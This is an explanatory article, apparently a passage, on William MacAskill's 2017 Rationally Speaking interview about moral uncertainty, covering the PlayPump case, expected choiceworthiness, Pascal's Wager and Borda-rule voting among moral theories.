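# Will MacAskill on the Rationally Speaking podcast: moral uncertainty and effective altruism

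## The podcast, its guest and the date of the episode

On 2 April 2017 the podcast *Rationally Speaking* released its 181st episode, an interview with William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford and one of the founders of the effective altruism movement. The host, Julia Galef, asked him mostly about moral uncertainty, which means being unsure what is right even when one knows all the relevant facts. For instance, a person might know exactly how farmers raise and slaughter chickens and still be unsure whether it is wrong to eat one. MacAskill thinks people should treat moral doubt much as they treat doubt about facts, by asking how likely each moral view is to be true and how much would be at stake if it were. Effective altruism, for which he is better known, came up mainly as background.

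Galef and Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science, launched the show in 2010, according to EA Forum's *Julia Galef*, a short biography on a discussion site for effective altruists. New York City Skeptics, a nonprofit that promotes critical thinking, produced the podcast. Its complete episode list, *Rationally Speaking Podcast*, shows no guest for many early episodes, in which the two hosts discussed subjects such as vegetarianism, free will or nihilism. Pigliucci's last episode as co-host was a live recording in April 2015. Galef then hosted alone, and the show became almost entirely an interview programme in which she challenged economists, psychologists and philosophers about their own work. She had studied statistics, and until 2016 she was president of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit she had co-founded to teach people to reason better. The 263rd and last episode, on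 whether cash is the best way to help the poor, came out on 23 December 2021.

The date of the MacAskill interview is well supported. New York City Skeptics list it under 2 April 2017, with a running time of 54 minutes and 17 seconds, and a bibliographic entry for the episode, Galef (2017), *Moral uncertainty (Will MacAskill)*, has the same date. It also fits the show's fortnightly schedule, since the neighbouring episodes came out on 20 March and 16 April. Sources agree less closely on the dates of other episodes. For example, the show's list dates Peter Singer's interview to 25 November 2013, while the EA Forum gives 24 November.

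### MacAskill and effective altruism before 2017

Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's time and money, and the movement of people who try to do this. On his website, MacAskill lists three organisations he co-founded as part of it. Members of Giving What We Can (2009) pledge at least a tenth of their income to charities they believe to be effective. 80,000 Hours (2011) focuses on how people use their time and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2012. MacAskill became an associate professor at Oxford in 2015 and published a popular book about the movement's way of thinking that same year.

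*Doing Good Better* (MacAskill, 2015) builds the method around five "key questions", the first of which is how many people benefit from an action, and by how much. MacAskill relies on the book's opening story, about a water pump called the PlayPump, to argue that such an obvious-sounding question needs a book. He alludes to it in the interview with Galef.

The PlayPump was a playground merry-go-round that pumped clean water from deep underground into a storage tank as children spun it. In theory, the women of a village would no longer have to work a hand pump or wait for the wind to turn a windmill. As MacAskill tells it, a South African advertising man named Trevor Field saw a model at an agricultural fair in Pretoria in 1989, bought the patent from the engineer who invented it, and spent five years improving the design. Field added the idea of selling advertising space on the sides of the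 tank to pay for maintenance. He installed the first pump in 1995 and had installed fifty by the turn of the millennium.

The World Bank gave the project an award in 2000, choosing it from 3,000 applicants. Steve Case, the chief executive of AOL, and his wife Jean agreed to fund it in 2005. Bill Clinton praised it in *Time*, Jay-Z raised money for it on tour, and Laura Bush, then First Lady, announced a $16.4 million grant at the start of a campaign to raise $60 million for 4,000 pumps. By 2009, Field's charity had installed 1,800 pumps in four countries.

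The trouble began with the mechanics. An ordinary merry-go-round is fun because it keeps spinning once it is up to speed, but a merry-go-round that is lifting water needs a constant push, and children tire of pushing. UNICEF reported that some children fell off and broke limbs and that others vomited from the spinning. In one village adults paid children to "play". Much of the time the women ended up turning the wheel themselves, which they found tiring and demeaning. The rest of the plan failed too:

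- Many pumps broke down within months, and villagers could not repair them, because a metal shell enclosed the working parts.
- Most communities never received the telephone number they were supposed to call for maintenance, and those that did never got an answer.
- The advertising boards stayed bare, since companies saw little point in advertising to people with so little to spend.

The argument against the PlayPump rests on a comparison with the hand pumps it replaced. The Zimbabwe Bush Pump, a standard hand pump with the same cylinder size, delivered about 1,300 litres an hour, five times as much as the PlayPump, and took less effort to use. The PlayPump cost $14,000, four times as much as the hand pumps it competed with. A dollar spent on PlayPumps therefore bought roughly a twentieth of the pumping capacity it would have bought in hand pumps, before counting repairs. One reporter worked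 out that a PlayPump would have to spin for 27 hours a day to meet the needs of a typical village. Another account, *An example of do gooding done wrong*, adds that the price was originally $6,500 and rose without explanation, and that $14,000 was equal to 64 years of local wages.

The American arm of the charity eventually closed, and the Cases' foundation publicly admitted that the programme had failed. Field's organisation kept installing the pumps in South Africa under another name, with corporate sponsors.

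MacAskill concludes that "when it comes to helping others, being unreflective often means being ineffective." He thinks that Field and his backers meant well, but that the appeal of happy children and free water kept them from asking whether the idea worked. The review at Marginal Revolution, *Doing Good Better* (2015), shows how he makes readers feel the same appeal by first telling the story as the uplifting tale the donors heard.

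That explanation is probably right about the celebrities. It fits the World Bank less well, because the award was meant for projects with high potential for development impact, and somebody presumably read the three thousand applications with that in mind. Everyone seems to have skipped two simple checks. Nobody had asked the villagers whether they wanted a PlayPump or compared its output with that of the existing pump. When investigators from a Swiss water consultancy eventually asked, many villagers said they preferred the old one.

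MacAskill follows the failure with a success. In the 1990s the economist Michael Kremer persuaded a Dutch charity in Kenya to test its school programmes by randomised controlled trial, the method drug companies use, in which chance decides which schools get the programme and which carry on as before. The first trial covered fourteen schools, seven with the programme and seven without. Extra textbooks helped only the best pupils, and flip charts and additional teachers had no effect. Kremer then tried treating the children for intestinal worms, with pills that cost pennies. Absenteeism fell by a quarter, and each treated child spent two more weeks in school. By MacAskill's figures, $100 of deworming added a total of ten years of attendance across all the pupils, at about five cents per extra day. Ten years later the treated children were working 3.4 more hours a week than the untreated ones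 and earning 20 percent more.

The evidence against the PlayPump is stronger than the evidence for deworming. A few measurements and a conversation with the women who used the PlayPump are enough to show why it was a bad buy. The case for deworming depends on how one analyses the trials, and by 2017 economists and epidemiologists were arguing over that in what became known as the "worm wars". In the episode before MacAskill's, Galef and David Roodman, an economics and public policy expert, discussed whether deworming pills are an effective way to fight poverty and how to make high-stakes decisions when all the evidence is flawed. MacAskill's general point survives, since the dispute is itself about evidence, but his showcase example was more open to doubt than a reader of the book's introduction would guess.

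### One appearance, and the guests who came before him

Galef began the interview by saying she could not believe she had not had MacAskill on sooner. He had been an obvious guest for years, and her endorsement appeared on the website for *Doing Good Better* in 2015. Yet the show has no separate episode on the book. In the New York City Skeptics list of 263 entries, MacAskill appears only at number 181, and nobody appears under Crouch, his earlier surname.

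The EA Forum biography of Galef also lists one episode with MacAskill, along with three with the economist Bryan Caplan and two each with the journalists Dylan Matthews and Kelsey Piper. All of these counts match the show's list. Anyone who remembers hearing MacAskill discuss effective altruism at length on a philosophy podcast around this time may be thinking of Very Bad Wizards. That podcast's guest page, *William MacAskill*, lists him on a September 2018 episode called "Effective Altruism and Moral Uncertainty", which ran for an hour and 43 minutes.

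Galef's explanation for the delay was that she had kept inviting other people to talk about effective altruism. The list bears her out, although Pigliucci was still her co-host for the first three of these conversations:

| Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | Holden Karnofsky, founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell | How to tell which charities work |
| November 2013 | Peter Singer, philosopher | Being a utilitarian in the real world |
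| November 2014 | Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours | Choosing a career that helps others |
| October 2016 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, mathematician at Oxford | Whether people today can affect the far future |
| **April 2017** | **William MacAskill** | **Moral uncertainty** |
| February 2019 | Rob Wiblin, research director of 80,000 Hours | How the organisation's career advice had changed |
| November 2020 | Angus Deaton, economist | Deaths of despair, and whether effective altruism can help the poor |
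| December 2021 | Toby Ord, philosopher at Oxford | Risks of a catastrophe that would end humanity's future |

By the spring of 2017, a regular listener had already heard about evaluating charities, giving, careers and the far future. That may be why Galef could spend most of an hour with one of the movement's founders on moral uncertainty, a problem from his academic work. The earlier episodes had also left this problem open. Singer is a utilitarian, who holds that people should always maximise total wellbeing, and the hosts had debated utilitarianism and virtue ethics with Todd when he was a guest. A person who cannot decide between such views still has to choose a career and a charity.

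Deaton was the one later guest who came on the show to disagree. He and Galef debated whether effective altruism can help the poor at all. Deaton had argued in *The Great Escape* (2013) that large flows of foreign aid can make a government less answerable to its citizens, because it no longer depends on them for revenue. If he is right, a trial like Kremer's could show that children attended school more often but miss this harm, because both groups of schools have the same government.

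## The 2017 interview: treating moral doubt as a risk

Deaton's worry about aid is about facts, so research could in principle settle it. MacAskill's interview with Galef concerned moral doubts that would remain even if research settled the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine a government that knows everything a carbon tax would do but still cannot decide whether to introduce one, because its members do not know how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now.

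### From the speeding driver to the steak

MacAskill began with a driver who is tempted to speed. There is a 99 percent chance that nothing goes wrong and the driver gains a little, which MacAskill scored as +1. There is a 1 percent chance of a terrible accident, which he scored as −1,000,000. Driving normally scores 0. The expected value of speeding is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

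0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −9,999.01

So the driver should not speed, although speeding would almost certainly turn out fine. At these odds, speeding is a bad bet whenever the harm is more than 99 times as large as the gain, so the argument does not need a number as large as a million. MacAskill made the same point with a beer that had a 1 percent chance of containing poison in a later interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

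MacAskill pointed out that expected value is a way of handling risk that does not presuppose utilitarianism or any other view about what matters. A driver who thinks that running someone over violates that person's rights can give the violation a large negative number and do the same calculation. The method does require each moral view to imply roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, and some views may not.

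MacAskill then applied the method to morality. A diner choosing between a steak and a risotto might have a credence, or degree of belief, of 10 percent that animals matter morally. The calculation replaces the value of an outcome with an option's choiceworthiness, meaning how strongly a moral view favours or opposes it. The option's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its choiceworthiness under each view, weighted by the diner's credence in that view.

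MacAskill gave no figures for these outcomes in the interview, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose choosing the steak is worth +1 if eating meat is permissible, because the diner would enjoy it more, and −100 if eating meat is wrong.

| | Animals do not matter (90%) | Animals matter (10%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | +1 | −100 | 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 |
| Risotto | 0 | 0 | 0 |

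The diner should order the risotto even while believing that the steak is probably fine. With these stakes, the two dishes have equal expected value at a credence of 1 in 101 that animals matter, so even someone 99 percent sure that they do not should narrowly prefer the risotto. But the answer depends just as much on the −100 assigned to the possible wrong. At 10 percent credence, the steak is the better choice if that wrong is less than nine times as weighty as the pleasure.

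Some philosophers have tried to avoid this weighing by arguing that the risotto is the safe choice, since it is permissible on every view and the steak only on some. MacAskill and colleagues reject this argument because enjoying a meal is a reason to choose it, even if not a moral one, and a diner who thinks animals do not matter has that reason to order the steak.

### Supporting a theory like a football team

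MacAskill complained to Galef that people support moral theories the way they support football teams. In 2018 he called this the "football fan model". People declare themselves libertarians or utilitarians and then act as if their favourite view were certain, although they would never treat a forecast or a medical diagnosis that way. In keeping with this complaint, he closed by naming Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the classic libertarian case for a minimal state, as a book he rejects but respects. Nozick thinks that taxing people to help others violates their rights, whereas MacAskill told Wiblin that Peter Singer's arguments for a duty to give away most of one's income had inspired him.

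Philosophers were late to study moral uncertainty, and MacAskill and colleagues count one modern book and fewer than twenty modern articles that deal with it at length. Catholic theologians had argued about it from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, because believers needed to know what to do when religious authorities disagreed. MacAskill told Wiblin that some theologians allowed any act that was probably permissible, while others forbade any act that might be a sin. A few considered both the disagreement and the severity of the possible sin, which is close to his own proposal. They seem to have abandoned this approach because they could not compare severity across moral views.

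MacAskill suggested to Wiblin that the idea is rare because people reason badly about probabilities, especially when they get no feedback. A driver who often takes corners too fast may eventually crash and learn from it, but a person can act on mistaken moral beliefs for a lifetime without being corrected.

### What a moral credence is a credence in

Galef asked what a moral credence refers to. The driver's 1 percent is the probability of an event that will or will not happen. The diner's 10 percent is much harder to interpret, because no observation would show that animals matter.

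MacAskill answered that moral uncertainty is about what you would believe after a very long period of idealised reflection. On this reading, the diner thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that such reflection would lead them to believe that animals matter.

How good this answer is depends on what morality is, though the calculation is the same whichever view is right. According to subjectivism, moral truth depends on a person's own attitudes. If the attitudes that count are the ones that would survive ideal reflection, then MacAskill has described exactly what the credence is about, and two people who would reach different conclusions could both be right. According to moral realism, there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. The diner's credence is then about such a fact, just as the driver's is about the road. Reflection is the best evidence available, but somebody could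 reflect perfectly and still be mistaken.

A third position, non-cognitivism, causes more trouble. On this view, a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and not a belief. If so, the strength of the attitude seems to have to represent both how sure a person is that an act is wrong and how wrong the act is. These can vary separately, since a person can be certain that a white lie is slightly wrong and unsure whether abortion is gravely wrong.

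MacAskill and colleagues examine several attempts to solve this problem, including one by the philosopher Andrew Sepielli. On Sepielli's account, being certain that breaking promises is wrong means being fully in favour of blaming people for it. Everyone should be certain that breaking promises is either wrong or not wrong, so everyone must be fully in favour of "blaming or not blaming". But then anyone who slightly doubts that breaking promises is wrong must prefer "blaming or not blaming" to blaming, and it is unclear what this preference means or how anyone could act on it. MacAskill and colleagues do not claim that no non-cognitivist account could work. Still, Galef's question is harder than the interview's brief answer suggests, because that answer assumes moral judgements are things people can believe.

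MacAskill later proposed idealised reflection as a project for all of humanity. In the 2018 interview he described a "long reflection", in which perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable, after humanity had reduced the risk of extinction to almost nothing.

### Giving, slavery and abortion

In the meat case, the diner gives up only a little pleasure by not eating meat. MacAskill also applied the argument to cases where the cautious choice requires a much greater sacrifice.

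Singer argued in 1972 that failing to give money to save a distant child is as wrong as walking past a child drowning in front of you. Many people dismiss this as too demanding, but on MacAskill's approach they should still ask how likely Singer is to be right. If they have even a moderate credence in his view, keeping the money risks doing something as bad as letting a child drown, while giving it away risks only an unnecessary sacrifice. MacAskill and colleagues give a second argument for the same conclusion. Most people think that killing is worse than letting die, but they should not be certain of this, so they should have some credence that letting strangers die is roughly as bad as killing them.

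The size of the sacrifice depends on what it costs to save a life. In the interview, MacAskill estimated that it costs $7,500 to literally save a life and $3,500 to do as much good as saving one. The lower figure counts other benefits, such as higher incomes, by converting them into the equivalent of lives saved.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, as updated in September 2025, gives these costs per life saved:

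- $3,500 for vitamin A supplements
- $4,000 for medicine to prevent malaria
- $4,500 for cash payments that encourage parents to have infants vaccinated
- $5,500 for malaria nets

These figures are averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500 (GiveWell 2021, since updated). A net costs about $6, so saving one life takes roughly 900 nets. GiveWell's largest grant so far, $276 million in 2026 for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, works out at about $4,100 per death averted.

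All of these strict costs are below MacAskill's $7,500, more likely because methods and the choice of programmes have changed than because saving lives has become cheaper. GiveWell thinks its top charities have probably become less cost-effective over time. It also calls its estimates "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. The estimates rest partly on moral judgements, such as how to weigh a higher income against a death averted, so they already include some of the moral uncertainty that a donor may want to take into account.

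The comparison with speeding has a weakness here, because a driver can deal with the risk by slowing down, but a donor who has given $5,500 faces the same choice about the next $5,500, with less left to live on after each gift. The argument supports giving until the sacrifice is large enough to balance the donor's credence in Singer's view, and donors have to judge for themselves when they have reached that point. MacAskill and colleagues say only that it is appropriate to donate "a substantial proportion" of one's resources.

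MacAskill also applied the argument to Aristotle, who defended slavery. Aristotle would have had a strong reason to oppose slavery if he had merely admitted that he might be mistaken about something so serious. The method is attractive because it might protect people from the worst errors of their own time, but it only works for someone who has some doubt. If Aristotle's credence that slavery was wrong was close to zero, the calculation would have given him little reason to change his mind.

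MacAskill attached conditions to his argument about abortion. He discussed an abortion at 20 weeks, and the 2020 book spells out what the argument assumes. A woman named Isobel thinks it unlikely that a fetus of that age has a right to life, but she is not extremely confident. She could have the child and give it up for adoption. Pregnancy, childbirth and separation from the child would be very hard on her, and these burdens count in favour of the abortion. If her credence in the right to life is 10 percent, the possible wrong would have to be about ten times as weighty as the burdens for adoption to be the better choice. It may well be that weighty if it is as bad as killing an adult. A woman who is much surer that the fetus has no such right, or for whom the pregnancy would be much worse, could reach the opposite answer by the same method.

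Other writers had stated the conclusion more strongly. The philosopher Ted Lockhart thought the argument, if sound, would make much of the philosophical debate on abortion unnecessary in practice. Brian Weatherson, reviewing Lockhart's book, thought the implications were so striking that they might count against the method.

### Why one doubt at a time misleads

MacAskill (2019) later argued in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* that philosophers had been drawing these practical conclusions too simply. His criticism applies to his own examples on the podcast, each of which isolates one moral doubt and assumes everything else is settled. A person who is unsure about animals is usually unsure about many other moral questions.

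For instance, the diner may also have some credence in Singer's view about giving. If a strict vegetarian diet costs an extra $1.53 a week, it costs about $3,200 over 40 years. By the GiveWell estimate MacAskill used, donating that much would do as much good as saving a life. The diner could instead eat the cheapest food available, including meat, and donate the difference. MacAskill answers the objection that vegetarian food is often cheaper by pointing out that it can't be cheaper than eating whatever costs least, which will sometimes be meat. This is correct, but it matters only to someone who would donate the savings.

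Doubts about population ethics, the study of how to value bringing new lives into existence, complicate matters further. According to the total view, adding a good life makes the world better. If that holds for animals, there is some reason to eat meat from animals that live well, since farmers would not have bred them without buyers, and a further reason not to eat animals that live miserably. The total view also gives Isobel a reason to have the child, even if a fetus has no right to life. But it gives couples the same kind of reason to conceive children, and few people who worry about abortion are willing to accept that.

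MacAskill is also cautious because there is more than one reasonable way to compare the stakes between theories. Suppose one theory holds that only humans matter and another that a cow matters as much as a human. The second theory might give cows the importance that humans have in the first, in which case eating beef could be a terrible wrong. Or it might give humans only the importance people usually give to cows, in which case much less is at stake. In the steak calculation, this could change −100 to −5, and at −5 eating the steak comes out ahead, with a score of +0.4. If one gives some credence to each comparison, the one with higher stakes tends to dominate. MacAskill finds this plausible up to a point, but not if the credence in the high-stakes comparison is very small.

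The paper also extends the argument to many questions that earlier writers had not considered. MacAskill and colleagues repeat these extensions in the book, and several of them share a pattern. Some reasonable views count a consideration in favour of an act, others give it no weight, and almost none count it against. A person who is unsure should therefore give it some weight:

- **Family and friends:** they should get somewhat more weight than strangers, even from someone who is fairly sure that everyone counts equally.
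- **People who are badly off:** a benefit to them should count for more than an equal benefit to people who are well off.
- **Suffering:** relieving it should count for more than adding happiness.
- **Art and nature:** great works and unspoiled places should count for something apart from anyone's enjoyment of them.

These results conflict, since by Singer's argument an undecided donor should send money abroad, while by the point about family the same donor should keep some of it at home. The pattern also relies on dismissing certain views as unreasonable, which amounts to giving them a credence close to zero.

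MacAskill and colleagues conclude that before anyone can draw practical lessons from moral uncertainty, they have to decide how likely the various moral views are. In the 2018 interview MacAskill called that task "incredibly difficult" and said it was not the question he was addressing. He did suggest judging moral theories by their record, as scientists judge theories by their predictions. The utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill argued for women's education and right to vote when common sense opposed them, whereas Immanuel Kant thought women had no place in civil society. That is some evidence for utilitarianism, but MacAskill acknowledged that the sample is small. This method also judges past theories by present-day moral beliefs, which are among the beliefs in doubt.

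## The 2017 interview: infinite stakes and a vote among moral views

An unreliable credence matters less when the possible wrong is enormous, because a large enough wrong carries great weight even at a small probability. Galef objected that this makes MacAskill's method look like Pascal's Wager. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is prudent to believe in God even if God probably does not exist, since a believer might gain infinite happiness while giving up little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* locates the argument in a passage of his *Pensées* headed "Infinite—nothing" and distinguishes it from attempts to prove that God exists. Many people feel sure the Wager is a trick, and an argument for vegetarianism with the same structure invites the same suspicion.

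MacAskill replied that wearing a seatbelt is sensible even though a crash on any one drive is very unlikely. According to the EA Forum post *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, people routinely prevent or insure against risks of about one in a million. The post questions only cases such as a 10^-20 chance of a benefit of 10^40, which seems a much worse bet than a certain benefit of 10^20 despite having the same expected value. A diner's 10 percent credence that animals matter is a hundred thousand times larger than one in a million, so if the argument about meat fails, it does not fail because the probability is tiny.

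### The coin toss outside the church

MacAskill conceded that infinite value is a real problem. If heaven is infinitely good, any chance of reaching it has infinite expected value, because p × ∞ = ∞ for every probability p above zero. Suppose going to church gives someone a 1 in 1,000 chance of heaven. If they toss a coin and go only on heads, the chance falls to 1 in 2,000. The expected value is still infinite, so by this calculation tossing the coin is as good as going.

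Rival religions raise the same problem. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* (2021) points out that Christianity and Islam have equal expected value, and that atheism equals both as long as there is some chance that atheists go to heaven and believers to hell. The calculation meant to support belief therefore doesn't favor any of the three.

On 6 August 2017, four months after the MacAskill interview, Galef released an episode about Pascal's wager with the philosopher Amanda Askell, whose blog post MacAskill had praised in his interview. According to New York City Skeptics, Askell is not religious but thinks the argument is much harder to rebut than most people suppose. She and Galef also discussed whether to round very small probabilities down to zero. *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (Askell, 2012) answers twenty objections in under a hundred words each.

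Askell answers the coin toss by imagining someone at the gates of heaven. Door A leads straight in. Door B gives a one in a billion chance of getting in and otherwise leads to annihilation. Both doors have infinite expected value, but nobody who wants to get in would be indifferent between them. So among options that offer a chance of infinite value, one should take the one with the highest chance. This rule favours church over the coin toss, and the likelier god over the less likely one. Askell also considers a god who rewards only atheists. She thinks the evidence probably points the other way, and that anyone who raises this possibility has already accepted the Wager and is quibbling about what God wants.

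She also blocks some of the usual exits:

- Someone who claims to have zero credence in God needs zero credence in every other infinite good as well, which is hard to justify.
- Treating a very small credence as zero means ignoring even extreme outcomes, and she thinks that is a bad principle.
- Putting an upper limit on how good anything can be looks ad hoc, and nobody should be certain that such a limit exists.

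Askell says that no completely satisfactory solution exists, and that many ways of avoiding the Wager are worse than accepting it. *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, by Hájek and Jackson, examines infinitesimal, imprecise and undefined probabilities as well as infinite utilities, each of which creates its own problems.

The two doors example is a convincing reason to rank infinite prospects by their probability, but it gives no reason to let them override everything finite, which is the part of the Wager people find hardest to accept. Askell accepts that part too, and writes that one still ought to wager even if believing felt like continuous torture.

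### A murderer at the door

Infinity gets into ethics through absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. The obvious way to put an absolute ban on lying into MacAskill's calculation is to score a lie as −∞. Take a woman named Sophie, who is 99 percent confident in utilitarianism and 1 percent confident in absolutism. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is:

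0.99 × (a large finite good) + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞

So it seems she must not lie. But silence or a truthful answer carries a small chance of leading her into a lie later, so those options score −∞ too, and she is back at the coin toss. If she also has some credence in an absolute duty to protect her family, lying might score both +∞ and −∞, which have no defined sum. Under Askell's rule, Sophie would have an answer again, but she would have to minimise the chance of breaking an absolute ban before considering anything else, and use the view she thinks 99 percent likely only to break ties.

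Finite scores do not necessarily solve the problem. Sophie's case comes from MacAskill and colleagues, who use it to argue against Lockhart's proposal to treat every moral view's best acts as equally good and every view's worst acts as equally bad. Suppose the worst act on Sophie's version of utilitarianism is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. Under Lockhart's proposal, lying to the murderer then counts as equally bad, and she should tell the truth even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001 percent.

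MacAskill replied to Galef that expected value already fails for infinities under empirical uncertainty. Someone with no moral doubts but a slight suspicion that heaven exists gets the same nonsensical results. This is a good defence of treating moral and factual doubt alike, since whatever repairs decision theory for one should repair it for the other. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to use the method now. Most people can ignore infinite rewards in daily life, but absolutism about lying has serious defenders, and occasions to lie are common.

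### Comparing a temperature with a length

A better reply is that assigning −∞ was a mistake. MacAskill and colleagues think that some moral theories rank acts without implying any degrees of wrongness. We can usually find the degrees by asking about gambles. A utilitarian thinks that saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50 percent chance of saving two, so on that view saving two is twice as good as saving one. On their reading of Kant, murder is worse than lying and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but no gamble between murdering and failing to help is exactly as bad as lying. We therefore can't tell whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help, and we can't calculate an expected value from the ranking alone.

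Even moral theories that recognise degrees of wrongness may have no common scale. MacAskill compared the problem to asking whether a difference in temperature is larger than a length. Changes can be compared within each scale. For example, going from 10 to 30 degrees is twice as large a change as going from 10 to 20. But neither scale determines how many degrees equal a metre. Similarly, a believer in rights thinks it wrong to kill one person to save fifty, a utilitarian thinks it wrong not to, and there may be no answer to whether more is at stake under one theory than the other.

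One might hope to set the exchange rate between two theories by using a case where they agree. MacAskill and colleagues try this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Both theories imply that saving Annie and Betty is twice as good as saving Annie alone, so one could treat the value of saving Betty as equal on both. Suppose a drug would give each woman nine more years, and that a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length.

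| Age now | Utilitarian value of saving Betty too | Prioritarian value of saving Betty too | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 − 16 = 9 | √25 − √16 = 1 | 9 |
| 64 | 73 − 64 = 9 | √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 | about 17 |

The exchange rate changes with the women's ages, so this point of agreement cannot provide a common unit. There may be no reasonable comparison here, whereas the difficulty with cows was choosing between two.

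Several philosophers concluded that weighing moral views against each other was hopeless. Edward Gracely called it "ultimately meaningless and fruitless" and recommended acting on whichever theory is most likely to be right. Derek Parfit described the problem as "fatal". If they are right, someone who is 59 percent confident in utilitarianism should always act as a utilitarian, which worried Galef.

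### Counting the votes

MacAskill's remedy, which he had published in the journal *Mind* in 2016, borrows from elections. Officials who count ballots know how each voter ranks the candidates, but they cannot compare how strongly two voters feel, and they manage to declare a winner anyway. MacAskill treats each moral view as a voter and gives it a weight equal to one's credence in it. He then counts by the Borda rule:

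1. For each view, an option's Borda score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.
2. Multiply each of these scores by the credence in that view, and add up the results.
3. Choose the option with the highest total.

In another interview, *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill gives a simpler version that counts only the options ranked lower. The two versions produce the same winner when there are no ties. With ties, the subtraction keeps the sum of each view's scores at zero, so no view gains or loses influence by treating options as equal.

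In the interview with Galef, MacAskill imagined someone with 59 percent credence in utilitarianism, 40 percent in virtue ethics and 1 percent in absolutism. Virtue ethics judges acts by what a person of good character would do. To see how the vote works, suppose this person's friend has written a bad novel and asks for an opinion. The options are to praise it falsely (A), criticise it gently (B) or decline to comment (C). The rankings are invented. From best to worst, a utilitarian ranks the options A, B, C, and a virtue ethicist ranks them B, C, A. An absolutist about lying rejects A and considers B and C equally acceptable.

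| | Utilitarianism (59%) | Virtue ethics (40%) | Absolutism (1%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: false praise | +2 | −2 | −2 | 0.36 |
| B: gentle criticism | 0 | +2 | +1 | **0.81** |
| C: no comment | −2 | 0 | +1 | −1.17 |

For example, the total for A is 0.59 × 2 − 0.40 × 2 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.36. Gentle criticism wins even though the majority view favours the lie, which answers Galef's worry. The method also keeps infinite stakes from dominating the result, since absolutism now changes no total by more than 0.02.

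But the answer to Galef depends on having a third option. If the friend insists on an opinion, saying nothing (C) is no longer possible, A scores 0.18 and B scores −0.18, and this person should lie. With only two options, a view with more than half the credence always wins. It is odd that an option nobody was going to choose should decide whether to tell the truth. MacAskill and colleagues admit they are unsure how serious this problem is. Scoring each option against every conceivable option would avoid it, but nobody could carry out that count.

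Galef also raised the idea of choosing at random among the views. Newberry and Ord later based a proposal on voting by proportional chances in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

The Borda rule can elect an option that no view ranks first. Suppose someone has 50 percent credence in each of two views, one ranking four options A, B, C, D and the other D, B, C, A. A and D each score 0, because their best score on one view cancels their worst on the other. B scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and C scores −1. B seems a sensible compromise, but it wins only because C is among the options. If C is removed, the other three options tie at 0. MacAskill and colleagues accept such ties because they think preferring the middle option would be risk-averse, and their default method is not.

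They give a more realistic example of compromise, in which a judge is nearly sure that a murder suspect is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him.

- A utilitarian view, with 35 percent of her credence, ranks these in that order.
- A common-sense view, with 34 percent, puts the retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction.
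- A stricter view, with 31 percent, puts acquittal first, then the retrial, then conviction.

If she followed the most likely view, she would convict an innocent man. Under the Borda rule, the retrial scores 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60. She is certain that the retrial is at least second best, but a rule based only on first choices leaves this out.

Many voting theorists would prefer a Condorcet method, which elects any option that beats every rival in one-to-one contests. In the case of the novel, the lie wins because it beats each alternative by 59 to 41. The favourite option of any view with more than half the credence will beat every rival in the same way, so a Condorcet method brings back the problem Galef was worried about.

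MacAskill and colleagues reject these methods for a different reason, which they illustrate with a military commander who is unsure between five moral views. When her credence in the strictest view rises from 1/16 to 1/4, one Condorcet method's recommendation switches from heavily arming her own soldiers to bombing an ammunition factory, which the strictest view ranks lower. Becoming more convinced of a view should not lead someone to do what is worse according to that view. Hervé Moulin proved that every Condorcet method, unlike the Borda rule, can fail in this way.

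Voting discards any information a theory does give about how much better one option is than another. False praise still earns only +2 from utilitarianism even if it would keep the friend from suicide. For this reason, the 2020 book reserves the Borda rule for theories that give only a ranking and combines it with other methods for the rest. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that the Borda rule and several similar approaches can prescribe a series of choices that is worse according to every theory one finds possible. This could happen with three equally likely views and three proposals, if each proposal is slightly good on two of the views and terrible on the third, and the third view is different each time. Every proposal passes by two votes to one, but the combined result is worse on every view than if all three had failed.

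### Two ways to flick a switch

The rule's main weakness is that splitting one option into near-copies can change the winner. MacAskill and colleagues credit this objection to the philosopher Graham Oddie and illustrate it with a runaway train heading for five workers. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one worker on another track, or push a large man in front of the train. She has 40 percent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last. The other 60 percent is split equally between two Kantian views that rank doing nothing first. One ranks flicking and pushing as equally bad, and the other ranks pushing as worse.

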